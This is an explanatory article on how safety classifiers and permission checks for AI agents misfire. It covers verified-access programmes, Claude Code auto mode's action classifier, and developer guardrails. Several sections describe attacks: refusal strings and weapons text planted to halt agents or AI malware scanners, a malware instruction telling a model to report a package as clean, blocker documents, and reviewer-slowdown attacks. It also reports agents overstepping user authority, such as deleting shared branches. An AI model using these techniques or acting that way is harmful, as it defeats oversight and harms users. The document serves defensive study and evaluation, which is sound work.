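Fallback makes a false alarm cheaper. Providers also try to prevent false alarms by relaxing the filters for customers whose identity and work they have checked. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its generally available models "block most cyber work". The programme, which previously had a single level of access, gained three tiers in October 2026. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets them out as follows:

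| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews with the US government |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
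| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

All three tiers cover Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, but not Fable. Approved customers lose little from Fable's absence because, according to the trade magazine R&D World, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the learned numbers that determine what a model can do. Only customers Anthropic has approved can use Mythos.

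Base rates support this approach. In the earlier example, about one flag in a hundred was right. If vetting removed nine tenths of the harmful requests, only about one in a thousand would be right at the same settings, and the case for blocking would be much weaker. But a vetted account is worth more to a thief, which helps explain the conditions. Applicants must prove their identity and confirm that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Anthropic retains their data by default to look for misuse. Red Team applicants also need background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of their testing work.

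Programs that call a model often identify themselves with an API key, a kind of password. Defense Access currently requires customers to replace these keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys. Anthropic recommends a system that issues short-lived credentials instead. A team whose agents run unattended on a stored key will have to change its set-up to keep the relaxed filters.

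### Who is left out

Customers on the free plan can't apply, and individuals can't go beyond Defense Access. According to an October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an organisation might not get access if Anthropic can't verify it, if its main business isn't defence, or if it operates in a country where someone could compel it to share its access. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

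Approval initially covers only an organisation's own code and systems. A security firm needs separate permission to use Claude on a client's systems. It can't yet get permission for a product that lets customers give the model their own instructions, so if it sells a security agent of that kind, its customers can't use the relaxed filters.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that selective access lets AI companies help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools. Anthropic's terms support that criticism, since the company can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. Relaxing the filters for everyone would also help attackers, so a provider that keeps strict filters has to decide who qualifies for access.

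For false alarms on material that agents read, the programme's largest gap is probably that it leaves out people who don't work in security. Anthropic says that everyday secure development doesn't require the programme, and advises organisations not to give access to staff outside security-related work. But many of the reported blocks affected people who were installing firmware, changing browser settings or maintaining ordinary software. Someone whose agent was blocked after printing a blocklist would have little security work to describe in an application.

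Verification establishes who the user is, but the false alarm comes from text that somebody else wrote. If a penetration tester's agent and an accountant's agent read the same harmless log, only the tester can get the filter relaxed. Anthropic warns that even approved users may have permitted work refused or blocked, but it doesn't estimate how often.

### Verified access for the life sciences

The Cyber Verification Program changes only the cybersecurity safeguards. If an approved security team's agent reads the files of a virology laboratory the team is protecting, the biology classifier can still stop the work.

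Anthropic's separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. R&D World reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had developed the programme with the US government and that it was open only to selected US organisations, by invitation. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that newer model is available to vetted organisations through both verification programmes.

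OpenAI's arrangements are similar. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions with service agreements with the company, and OpenAI acknowledges there that the standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers". The application form in *Trusted access for biology research* lists approved uses, from vaccine development to data analysis and supervised scientific education. OpenAI also asks applicants to confirm that they have channels for reporting misconduct and controls against insider misuse.

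A university or drug company can meet such conditions much more easily than a student working alone or a volunteer who maintains health software. Famulare's institute might well qualify, but a volunteer who connected the same server of disease statistics to Claude Code probably wouldn't, even though the server's name would be just as harmless.

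## Text planted to make an agent stop

The blocklists and server names in the reported cases set off filters by accident, but someone who knows what a filter reacts to can also plant such text in a web page, code comment or shared document to halt the agents that read it. This is a form of denial of service, an attack that makes a service unavailable. A low false-positive rate is little protection because it measures errors on ordinary text. An attacker only has to find one harmless text that the filter wrongly flags, and can then reuse it.

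### Halting a model without instructing it

The better-known danger of hostile text is prompt injection, which hides instructions in material an agent reads to redirect the agent. Prompt injection works only if the model obeys, whereas a planted trigger only has to set off the filter, even if the model would have ignored the text or recognised the trick.

Two variants of Shai-Hulud, malware that spreads through public collections of software packages, show different ways that planted text can interfere with an AI scan. According to the security company StepSecurity, one contains text telling any model that reads the file to ignore the code below and report the package as clean. An earlier malware prototype that Check Point Research analysed took the same approach. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026) describes the other variant, which opens with text resembling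 classified documents about weapons. If a filter reacts to this text, the scan ends without a verdict instead of reporting the package as clean.

### Experiments from 2024

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, used an automated search to find short texts that made a safety classifier flag harmless requests, including programming questions and maths problems. Texts of about 30 characters caused Llama Guard 3, a version of Meta's open classifier, to block over 97% of requests. In one set of tests, the classifier blocked 98.8% of requests when the text came at the end and 83.5% when it came at a random point, which is more like a passage inside a file.

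That search relied on Llama Guard's internal parameters, which Meta publishes. Without such access, the attack blocked less than 16% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attack also weakened as requests grew longer, and the longest had about 3,000 characters, a small fraction of what a coding agent reads. The attacker had to alter the template that the user's program wraps around each request, so the threat is closer to a tampered instruction file than to a hostile web page.

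Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, attacked retrieval systems, which search a collection of documents and give a model the best matches along with the user's question. For each question, they added one "blocker" document to the collection. They counted a question as jammed if the system had answered it before but no longer did. On six small open models, the blockers jammed between 28% and 73% of questions, although most of the documents the model received were clean. On eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the same blockers jammed between 0% and 13%.

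These were mostly refusals by the model, which often replied that it lacked information, so they are only indirect evidence about filters. But they show that a defence against prompt injection may not stop jamming. StruQ, which trains a model not to follow instructions found in data, cut the success rate of an explicit instruction to refuse from 70% to 20% on the Mistral model, but the success rate of the blockers, which contained no instructions, rose from 35% to 50%. That rise may be due to chance, since the test used only 20 questions. Another defence of this type, SecAlign, cut the blockers' success rate to 5%, but it can also make a model ignore legitimate instructions.

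Shafran and colleagues also found that Llama 2 7B, which one safety benchmark rated the most trustworthy of three similar models, was the easiest of them to jam. They suggest that attackers have more to exploit in a model that readily declines unsafe questions.

### What still works on newer models

In *Hoist with His Own Petard*, Suo, Shang and colleagues (2025) planted requests for forbidden help in the document collection, with wording that drew the model away from the user's question. The attack is partly prompt injection, since the model has to act on the planted request. It blocked 79% of questions to GPT-4 in one dataset and about 25% in two others.

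The attack has become less effective. Li, Wang and colleagues repeated it on newer models in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (2026). On one dataset, it blocked 75% of questions to Llama 3 8B, a small open model, but only 6% to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. With a filter for prompt injection, its success rate on GPT-5.2 fell to zero.

Li and colleagues' own attack uses documents that contain no instructions but present the subject of a harmless question as risky or restricted, so the model refuses by its own standards. They prepared the documents on one model and tested them on others, which works because companies train their models to refuse similar things. After filtering, the attack succeeded 67.3% more often, in relative terms, than the best earlier attacks. A related method in *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) makes models hedge or defer judgement instead of refusing. A user is less likely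 to notice this, and a program that looks for refusals would miss it.

### A reviewer that never finishes

Some agents have a second model that reviews each action before the agent takes it, as Guardian does in Codex. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, found that planted text can keep such a reviewer analysing long after it would normally have reached a verdict. Text that they developed on one open model made eight others write between 13 and 63 times as much as usual. They then tried the attack on complete agents in four test environments:

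| Type of agent | Test environment | Largest slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Several agents working together | LangGraph | 148 times |
| Web | BrowserGym | 131 times |
| Coding | OpenHands | 36 times |
| Desktop | OSWorld | 18 times |

At the highest rate, a two-second check would take almost five minutes. The agent has to wait even though the reviewer doesn't flag anything, so this isn't strictly a false positive. When several agents share a reviewer, a single document can delay all of them.

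Limiting the reviewer's output doesn't solve the problem. If the agent goes ahead when the reviewer reaches the limit, an attacker can get a harmful action past the review. If the agent stops, the attacker has halted it. More capable reviewers sometimes took even longer.

### Anthropic's refusal-test string

The simplest trigger came from Anthropic, whose 2025 documentation gave developers a string that made Claude refuse, so that they could test how their programs handled refusals. Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, points out that anyone could put it in a document, support ticket or log that a Claude-based system would read. People could also use the string to check whether a service ran on Claude, since only Claude reacted to it.

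aphyr, a website owner, put the string on test pages, and Claude ended conversations in which it read them. The trick was unreliable because the string worked only in certain parts of a page, and Claude often read a stored copy instead of fetching the current version. A site owner may have legitimate reasons for wanting to keep an AI system away, so not everyone who plants such text is attacking someone.

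In *The Refusal String Attack* (March 2026), clawtom, an AI agent built on Claude, describes the best-documented incident. Someone had left the refusal string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page, with a comment about testing "the claude killswitch". Every scheduled run that fetched the page then failed. The logs recorded usage policy violations, which made it look as if the agent was doing something wrong, so its operator first removed its Wikipedia task. The runs still failed, probably because the string remained in the saved context. It took twelve hours to find the cause. The operator then cleared the context and added code to replace the string before it reached the model. The agent's post is the only source for these events.

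According to Frichette, Anthropic had disabled the string by May 2026, and Anthropic's documentation no longer mentions it. That removes a trigger anyone could copy, but a classifier can still mistake ordinary text for something dangerous.

### Malware with text about weapons

Cohen, a researcher at the security company JFrog, gave the same Shai-Hulud file to several models. Claude's filter blocked the analysis in the chat service, over the API and in Claude Code. Gemini's filter blocked it over the API but not in the chat service. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the malicious code and the planted text.

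In the blocked cases, the model had already begun to describe the suspicious code when the filter replaced its response with a refusal. This is much stronger evidence than most user reports, because it shows that the model could analyse the file and that the filter stopped it.

*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) reports a different result for Claude Opus 4.6. Planted comments, legal threats and text about weapons of mass destruction had no effect in any of seven tests, and the model dismissed them as dead code or prompt injection. However, readable code that worked like malware made it refuse in all three tests. The two studies used different texts, and Anthropic reportedly updated its classifier with the next Opus model, so both results may be right. An attacker can't assume that text that stops one version of Claude will stop another.

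Attackers are trying to stop AI agents with planted text. The security company ESET found a decoy request for help building a nuclear weapon in a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. The request was in a comment, which a computer skips when it runs the script. ESET also says that another company, Socket, found policy-triggering text in malicious packages for the programming language Python. SC Media reports that Socket found 37 malicious files across 19 packages in one such campaign, which targeted software for biological data.

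These were real attacks, and the text makes sense only if the attackers expected an AI scanner. But neither ESET nor Cohen reports that the text caused a deployed scanner to miss malware. The evidence that the text can stop a scan comes from Cohen's tests.

### What an attacker gains

The most serious risk is a security review that stops without anyone noticing. Olejnik explains in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that when the model stops, an automated auditor calls no tools and collects no evidence, yet the record can look like a normal completion. For example, according to Anthropic's current documentation, when a developer submits requests as a batch, the API lists a refused request as "succeeded" and records the refusal inside the result. A program that counts every completed scan without findings as clean would therefore approve the package under review.

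Retries can also use up an agent's budget, especially if it runs on a schedule, but a spending limit caps that loss. Sticky routing creates a less obvious risk. An attacker could plant a trigger near the start of a software project so that a weaker model does most of the review and might miss a flaw. Nobody appears to have documented such an attack.

Outside security, someone could use jamming to suppress information. Shafran and colleagues give the example of a business owner who wants to keep bad reviews out of AI-generated summaries. Unlike a false summary, a refusal contains no claims that readers could check against the reviews.

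### Defences and their costs

Cohen recommends treating a refusal as a missing result and sending the file to conventional analysis or to a person, and ESET gives similar advice. This closes the most dangerous gap, but it lets an attacker create work for analysts. If an analyst needs 15 minutes per refusal, 200 harmless packages with planted text would take 50 hours.

Conventional rules that search for known patterns or monitor a program's behaviour still detect malware containing planted text, according to a technical description quoted in Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026). The planted text mainly affects systems that consult a language model first. It can also help a scanner, because text meant to manipulate the reader is enough to make a file suspicious.

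Replacing a known string before it reaches the model takes little effort and solved the problem on Wikipedia, but it can't cover every passage about weapons. Cohen also suggests clearly marking the file as data. That may help the model resist prompt injection, but the text could still trigger a filter that scores the entire context.

Using models from several companies would have helped in Cohen's test, where some models read the whole file. But this costs more, and Li and colleagues' results suggest that one document can sometimes make several companies' models refuse. Verified access for security teams wouldn't help against planted text about biological weapons, because it leaves the biology safeguards in place.

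Screening for unnatural text works well against some attacks. Shafran and colleagues' blockers were mostly gibberish, and they averaged 291 on a standard measure of how unpredictable text is, compared with 16 for clean documents. But such screening would miss a fluent paragraph about weapons, and Zhou and colleagues report that filters also missed their text. Rewording users' questions reduced jamming to 16% or less, but even without an attack, the system then did not answer 5% to 14% of the questions it had answered in their original wording.

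Making the classifier itself more resistant was harder. Zhang and colleagues tried two existing methods on the classifiers they had attacked. Both reduced the attack's success, but the classifiers then caught less than 30% of harmful requests and flagged more than 10% of harmless ones.

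## Judging an agent's actions without its tool results

The safety classifiers described so far score the files and pages an agent has read, so harmless text in a file can set them off. In auto mode, which Anthropic announced on 24 March 2026 according to *Claude Code Auto Mode*, Claude Code also uses a second model to decide whether the agent may carry out an action. This action classifier compares the agent's command with the user's request, without reading the files or pages the agent has read.

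Anthropic built auto mode because people had stopped paying attention to permission prompts. Claude Code used to ask before running a command or changing a file, and users approved 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Auto mode uses a classifier that is meant to stop actions the user wouldn't want, such as deleting a colleague's work or sending a password to an outside server. Separate filters run alongside it to check for copied text and dangerous knowledge.

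### What the classifier receives

Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's prose, the descriptions the agent attaches to its calls, and all tool results. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the classifier also receives CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions, but not read-only calls such as file searches.

In Anthropic's simulated login fix, project files and program output made up 45% of the text. The action classifier would receive none of that directly, but it would see any old lines an edit quotes from a file, because they are part of the tool call.

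A subagent needs extra checks because the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, which makes any task look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the task before the subagent starts and reviews the work when the subagent finishes. If the classifier flags the finished work, the main agent still gets the subagent's report, with a warning at the top.

The published design may not describe every current session. In many sessions, Anthropic's servers now review actions as part of the request to the main model, which includes the tool results. Anthropic says tool results are removed only from the classifier requests that Claude Code itself sends.

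### One command from request to verdict

One example in Anthropic's account comes from its log of internal incidents. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a project's code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them.

In auto mode, Claude Code first checks a command against its allow rules. These include a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as file reads and text searches, and users can add commands they trust. Auto mode suspends rules that allow any code to run, such as one approving every Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands bypass the classifier. A command that deletes branches matches no allow rule unless the user has written one for it.

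The next step exempts edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo with version control. Deleting branches on a server isn't a file edit, so the command goes to the classifier.

The classifier first outputs a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If it flags the command, it reads the same record again with an instruction to reason carefully. It checks the command against more than twenty block rules, then against a list of exceptions, and then against what the user authorised. It has to consider what the command would do in practice, including, for instance, the contents of a script that the agent wrote earlier and now tries to run.

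Here the classifier would block the command, since the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. If the user had named the branches on the server and asked the agent to delete them, the classifier could have let the command through.

### Tests of the two stages

Anthropic tested the classifier on real tool calls by its employees, on real "overeager" actions, in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised, and on synthetic attempts to steal data:

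| Test set | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data-theft attempts | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only what the first flags, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first misses. If nearly all the real tool calls were harmless, the first stage wrongly flagged about 850 and the second released about 810 of them. The second stage also released about one in nine of the overeager actions that the first caught.

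The 17% figure represents about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted something the user said too broadly. For example, it treated "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the history of a shared project. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

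Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives newer figures for missed dangers. In a study of 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. The announcement gives no new false-positive rate. It reports that about 10% of sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a denial, but not how many of those denials were mistaken. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* repeats the earlier 0.4% figure.

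Auto mode did much worse in an independent test with deliberately ambiguous requests. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests about running and deploying software in which the user's aim was clear but the exact target, scope or risk was not. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, auto mode allowed 115 of the 142 actions that went beyond the user's authority (81%) and blocked 22 of the 111 harmless actions (20%).

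Those totals include actions that never reached the classifier. Among the 160 actions in the tier it reviews, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. These percentages imply that 51 of the 115 misses were exempt from review, presumably because most were edits to project files. The benchmark places authorised and unauthorised targets side by side, so its error rates are a poor guide to those in ordinary work. But they suggest that the 0.4% rate depends on most everyday actions being easy to judge.

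### Why Anthropic removed the tool results

The main reason to withhold tool results from the classifier is to resist prompt injection. Suppose an agent reads a file with an instruction to post the project's passwords to a web address "for validation", and obeys it. The classifier sees the command that sends the passwords but not the file, so the planted text can't influence it. The classifier can still tell that the user never asked for this. Anthropic also removes the agent's prose, because the agent might argue that the user had already given permission.

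The other reason to leave out tool results is that a shorter record seems easier to judge. When Anthropic included the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier did worse on the overeager actions. Anthropic suspects that the longer record was harder to read and gave the agent's framing more influence. Because this test added both at once, it doesn't show how much of the decline came from the tool results.

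Another variant removed the user's messages too and kept only the tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested. Anthropic published no error rates for either variant.

The design also prevents the kind of false alarm users reported with safety classifiers. If a command prints a 17,000-line blocklist, the action classifier receives the command but not the list. Text about weapons in a web page can't trigger the classifier either, unless the agent copies that text into a tool call.

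It is harder to measure how much auto mode adds to the main model's own resistance to prompt injection. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, which also has a separate scan of tool results. But with permission checks turned off, the average success rate was 0.09%, so the models were already resisting nearly all the attacks. Anthropic acknowledges that prompt injections have got past its defences in other cases.

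### What the classifier can't find out

Without tool results, the classifier can't check where a value came from. Suppose a user says "cancel my job", and the agent looks up the jobs running on a shared group of computers and tries to cancel job abc123. The classifier doesn't receive the list of jobs, so it can't check whether abc123 was on that list, whether it belonged to somebody else or whether the model made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for better resistance to prompt injection.

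Missing results can also cause false alarms. An agent may run a command to check whether a code repository is public, but according to Anthropic's configuration guide, the classifier doesn't receive the output of such a check in requests sent by Claude Code. The user has to state in a message whether the repository is public. The classifier also blocks a command that deletes a folder named by a variable if the record doesn't contain the variable's value. The agent can avoid this block by writing out the folder's full path.

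Files already in the project are a more general problem, because a short command can run code that the classifier has never received. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of "make clean && make", which removes old build files and compiles a program again. What it deletes depends on the project's Makefile, so the same command can remove only files that the computer can regenerate in one project and the source code in another.

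To test this, Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command destroys a protected file, and paired each with a harmless twin with the same request and command. They found that approvers relying on text blocked both the dangerous commands and their harmless twins. Their own system, Caper, runs the command in a sealed copy of the workspace, records what changes, and gives the approving model a short report. Caper then keeps the result or restores the earlier state. Harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper and in at least 35.3% with each of the six existing systems they tested. Caper blocked about one of the 102 harmless twins (1.0%).

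Auto mode was among those six systems, but Wu and colleagues ran it with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so the result doesn't measure the version Anthropic operates. Caper also gives its approver shortened tool outputs, so hostile text could reach it. The approver is told to treat everything it receives as evidence and not to obey it, but this protects it less than leaving the text out would.

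Anthropic has since added some of the missing information without sending the classifier whole tool results. Before a command that would discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks the state of the repository and passes what it finds to the classifier. Auto mode also checks whether code is about to go to a public or a private destination. Developers can attach their own notes to a tool result for the classifier to read.

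Some evidence suggests that this helps. The AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding work, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context of this kind. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never received, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic doesn't report how the change affected false alarms.

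### Continuing after a denial

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code returns the denial to the agent as a tool result, with an instruction to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. In most sessions the denial names the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration". The same model then continues the task, so the user doesn't lose capability as they would in a fallback.

Even at a false-positive rate of 0.4%, a task with 200 reviewed actions has a 55% chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. With this design, false alarms add less than one extra attempt per task on average.

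An agent can recover from a block because the classifier judges each new action. If it can't delete branches, for example, it can list them for the user and ask which ones to remove. Trying a different action wouldn't help with a safety classifier that scores the entire context.

After three denials in a row, or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user to approve actions. At launch, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached either limit. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the agent in such a run now keeps working, but the blocked action still doesn't run.

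If false alarms were independent, the chance of getting one on each of three harmless actions in a row would be about one in 16 million. In practice, Anthropic says, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. For example, it treats a company's own storage as an outside destination until someone adds it to the list of trusted places. The user can also clear many blocks by explicitly requesting the action, but a request to force-push has to name the branch, so "you can force-push" isn't enough.

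A content filter can also stop the action classifier. The classifier is normally a Claude model, and its requests pass through a separate safety check on the API. If something in the conversation triggers this check, the classifier returns no verdict and Claude Code denies the action. According to Anthropic's guide to error messages, retrying won't help here either.

When Claude Code sends the request itself, it leaves out tool results, so they can't contain the trigger. The trigger could be in the user's messages, the standing instructions or text that the agent copied into a tool call. Claude Code used to report these refusals as genuine denials and count them towards the two limits. It now tells the agent that the action hasn't been judged unsafe and to continue with other work. The user can switch to another mode and approve the action by hand.

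### Actions and dangerous text

Auto mode can work without seeing the files because much of the harm it guards against is visible in the command. A filter for dangerous knowledge guards against harm in the text itself. If a model writes working instructions for making a nerve agent, there may be no later action to block.

Those instructions could appear in the agent's reply to the user, which auto mode removes from the classifier's record, or in a new file in the project folder, which auto mode exempts from review. A knowledge filter has to check both. The difference is clearest in cybersecurity, where auto mode's default rules allow an agent to read, review and write security-related code as part of its task, while Anthropic's safety classifiers block much of this work.

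In auto mode, the user is usually the person the check protects, so a clear request can make a risky action acceptable. A knowledge filter can't treat the user's approval as evidence of safety, because someone trying to build a weapon would approve every step. It would need rules that no request can override. Auto mode has one such rule built in, against data theft, and organisations can add their own.

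A provider could instead remove only the tool results from a safety classifier's input and continue to check everything the model writes. An agent could then read a blocklist without triggering the classifier. But a user could put a dangerous question in a file and type "answer the question in notes.txt". If the answer were a list of temperatures and times, the classifier might not recognise it as harmful without the question. Exchange classifiers exist to catch such combinations. Removing tool results would also make a recitation check misfire more often, because they may be the only evidence that a passage came from the user's own disk.

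Letting an agent continue after a denial is easier to reuse. If a safety classifier blocked a single tool call by mistake, the agent could receive the denial and continue with its other work. This would help only if the trigger was in the blocked output and not in the context. This approach would also let an attacker try repeatedly and see some sign of which attempts failed, so a provider would probably allow far fewer than 20 denials for work involving weapons.

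## Checking each kind of text by its source

Auto mode's action classifier can work without tool results, but filters for dangerous knowledge and copied text often need them. Such a filter could receive everything and apply different rules to different parts if it had source labels, which show where each passage came from. The agent program could supply these labels because it assembles the context. More detailed labels could name the tool, file or website.

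### What a filter can do with a label

The 17,000-line blocklist that the agent printed could reach the filter with a label marking it as a tool result. The filter could then skip the list and check only the user's request and the model's output, apply a higher threshold to the list than to typed text, or let the list through with a warning to the model. The system could also keep the label attached to the list as the agent acts, and check the label if the agent tries to send part of the list to an outside address.

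A higher threshold makes sense for files if harmful ones are rarer than harmful requests, because a larger share of the alarms on files will be false. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of harmful texts and 0.09% of harmless ones. If one typed security question in 1,000 is harmful, about half the alarms on typed questions are correct. If only one log file in 100,000 belongs to a harmful task, about 1% of the alarms on log files are correct. These rates are invented, and a provider would have to measure its own. They would also change once people learned that the filter was more lenient with files.

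### Filters that developers control

Amazon, Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI all offer filters that developers can attach to their own agents. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* says that Guardrails, the filter in Amazon's Bedrock service, doesn't evaluate tool results, tool definitions or the arguments of tool calls when used through Bedrock's chat interface. NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library* warns that the library's input checks don't cover tool messages either. OpenAI's *Guardrails* says that input checks in its Agents SDK, a library for building agents, run only on the user's initial input. Microsoft lets users of its Foundry Agent Service place checks on the user's input, the tool call, the tool's response and the final output.

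| System | Does it check tool results by default? | What the developer can add | What an alarm on a tool result does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedrock Guardrails, chat interface | No | A separate check after any tool call | The developer decides |
| Foundry Agent Service | Only if the agent's guardrail includes them | A check on responses from supported tools | Stops the agent |
| NeMo Guardrails | No | Checks on retrieved passages and tool results | Can drop or edit a retrieved passage |
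| OpenAI Agents SDK | No | A check on each custom function tool | Replaces the result or halts the run, as the developer chooses |

Anthropic's safety classifiers review everything the model reads. The filters from AWS, NVIDIA and OpenAI don't check tool results by default, so they would not react to a blocklist in one. But AWS and NVIDIA describe this omission as a security gap to close, not as protection against false alarms. These filters also don't replace the checks that a model's provider runs. A developer who keeps a log out of a Bedrock guardrail may still get a refusal from the classifiers that come with Claude.

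In Bedrock's other interface, Guardrails does the opposite and checks the whole prompt unless the developer tags the parts to check, according to AWS's *Apply tags to user input to filter content*. The same file can therefore trigger the filter if the agent pastes it into an untagged prompt but not if it arrives as a tool result in the chat interface. AWS suggests tagging only the current message when earlier ones may already have passed a check. For an agent, that would prevent one old passage from triggering the filter at every later step.

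AWS recommends ending the tag's name with a new random string in every request. If the name never changed, a malicious user could close the tag early and put text after it, where Guardrails wouldn't check it. A web page that the developer left outside the tags could probably also include a tagged passage about weapons and trigger a filter that was supposed to skip the page.

The chat interface has a field for the same purpose, but its rules are less clear. AWS says that once a developer marks any text this way, Guardrails skips everything else in the messages, but in an example later on the same page, a filter for banned words still checks unmarked text. Developers can see in a log how many characters Guardrails checked (39 out of 72 in one of AWS's examples).

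Microsoft describes separate document checks for models in the older version of its Foundry portal. The filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm run on the latest user message. A developer can mark a web page or email as a document so that other filters check it for hidden instructions and check whether the model's answer agrees with it. Microsoft doesn't say that the harm filters skip a marked document inside the user's message. One of its examples puts the document in the system prompt instead, where those filters shouldn't check it.

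A developer who wants to check every tool result may not be able to. Microsoft says Foundry's tool checks work with eight kinds of tool, which don't include MCP servers. OpenAI's tool checks don't cover tools that run on its own servers or the built-in tools for running commands and editing files, which a coding agent is likely to use most. NeMo Guardrails can check tool results before the model reads them, but only with a newer engine called IORails, according to NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *Tool Calling*, if the developer's configuration doesn't suit that engine, the library switches to the old one and logs a warning. The checks could then be missing without anyone noticing, unless the developer reads the log or has set the library to raise an error.

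### Stopping the agent or losing one result

If a filter in Foundry flags a tool's response, the agent stops immediately and does not save the flagged content. This prevents the content from staying in the context and triggering the filter again, but it also ends an unattended task. For false positives, Microsoft advises developers to exempt trusted sources or switch from blocking to "annotate" mode, which records the flag and lets the text through. However, according to Microsoft's overview of guardrails, agents don't support annotation without blocking.

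The sample code in AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* handles flagged user messages and flagged tool results differently. When the filter flags a user message, the program replaces the whole conversation with a notice of the block. When it flags a tool result, the program replaces only that result with a similar notice, and the agent carries on. Because the program replaces the entire result, one suspicious line can make the agent lose a long web page. NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails* describes retrieval rails that can be more selective with retrieved documents, rejecting a single passage or masking part of it before the model reads it.

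How the system responds to a flag matters more than a modest difference in error rates. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of tool results and an agent reads 200 results, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87%, assuming the errors are independent. If every alarm stops the agent, most such tasks will stop. If an alarm only removes the flagged result, the agent loses two of the 200 on average, and if it only adds a warning, the agent gets an average of two unnecessary warnings.

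The AWS article also recommends a different guardrail for each tool, with strict filtering for web searches and a check for personal data in customer records. For finer control, AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a service that only returns scores from 0 to 1. The developer's program chooses the threshold and the response, so it could block a typed request at 0.7 and add a warning to a file at 0.9. The developer still has to set these thresholds well, and a badly written check misfires no matter how the text's source is labeled. For example, sample code in OpenAI's documentation replaces any tool result containing "sk-", which begins many secret keys but also appears in "risk-free" and "task-based".

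### Labels that follow the data

A label on a file is of limited use if it disappears when the agent copies something out of the file. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Edoardo Debenedetti, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a research system that keeps labels attached to the data. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model, which has no tools, reads the notes and extracts the address. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.

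Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy. If someone has planted a different address in the notes, the interpreter can detect that the address came from the notes and that its owner isn't allowed to read the document. It can then block the email or prompt the user. The planted text can't change the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the notes. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% with these protections, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

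A record like this would also let auto mode's classifier check whether job abc123 came from the list of running jobs, which it can't do now. And it avoids false alarms over vocabulary, since a policy about who may receive a document doesn't depend on the words in it. But labels can also cause false alarms. A harmless summary that draws on one confidential file inherits that file's restrictions, so the system may block the summary or ask the user about it. Users who approve 93% of permission requests may not read these requests any more carefully.

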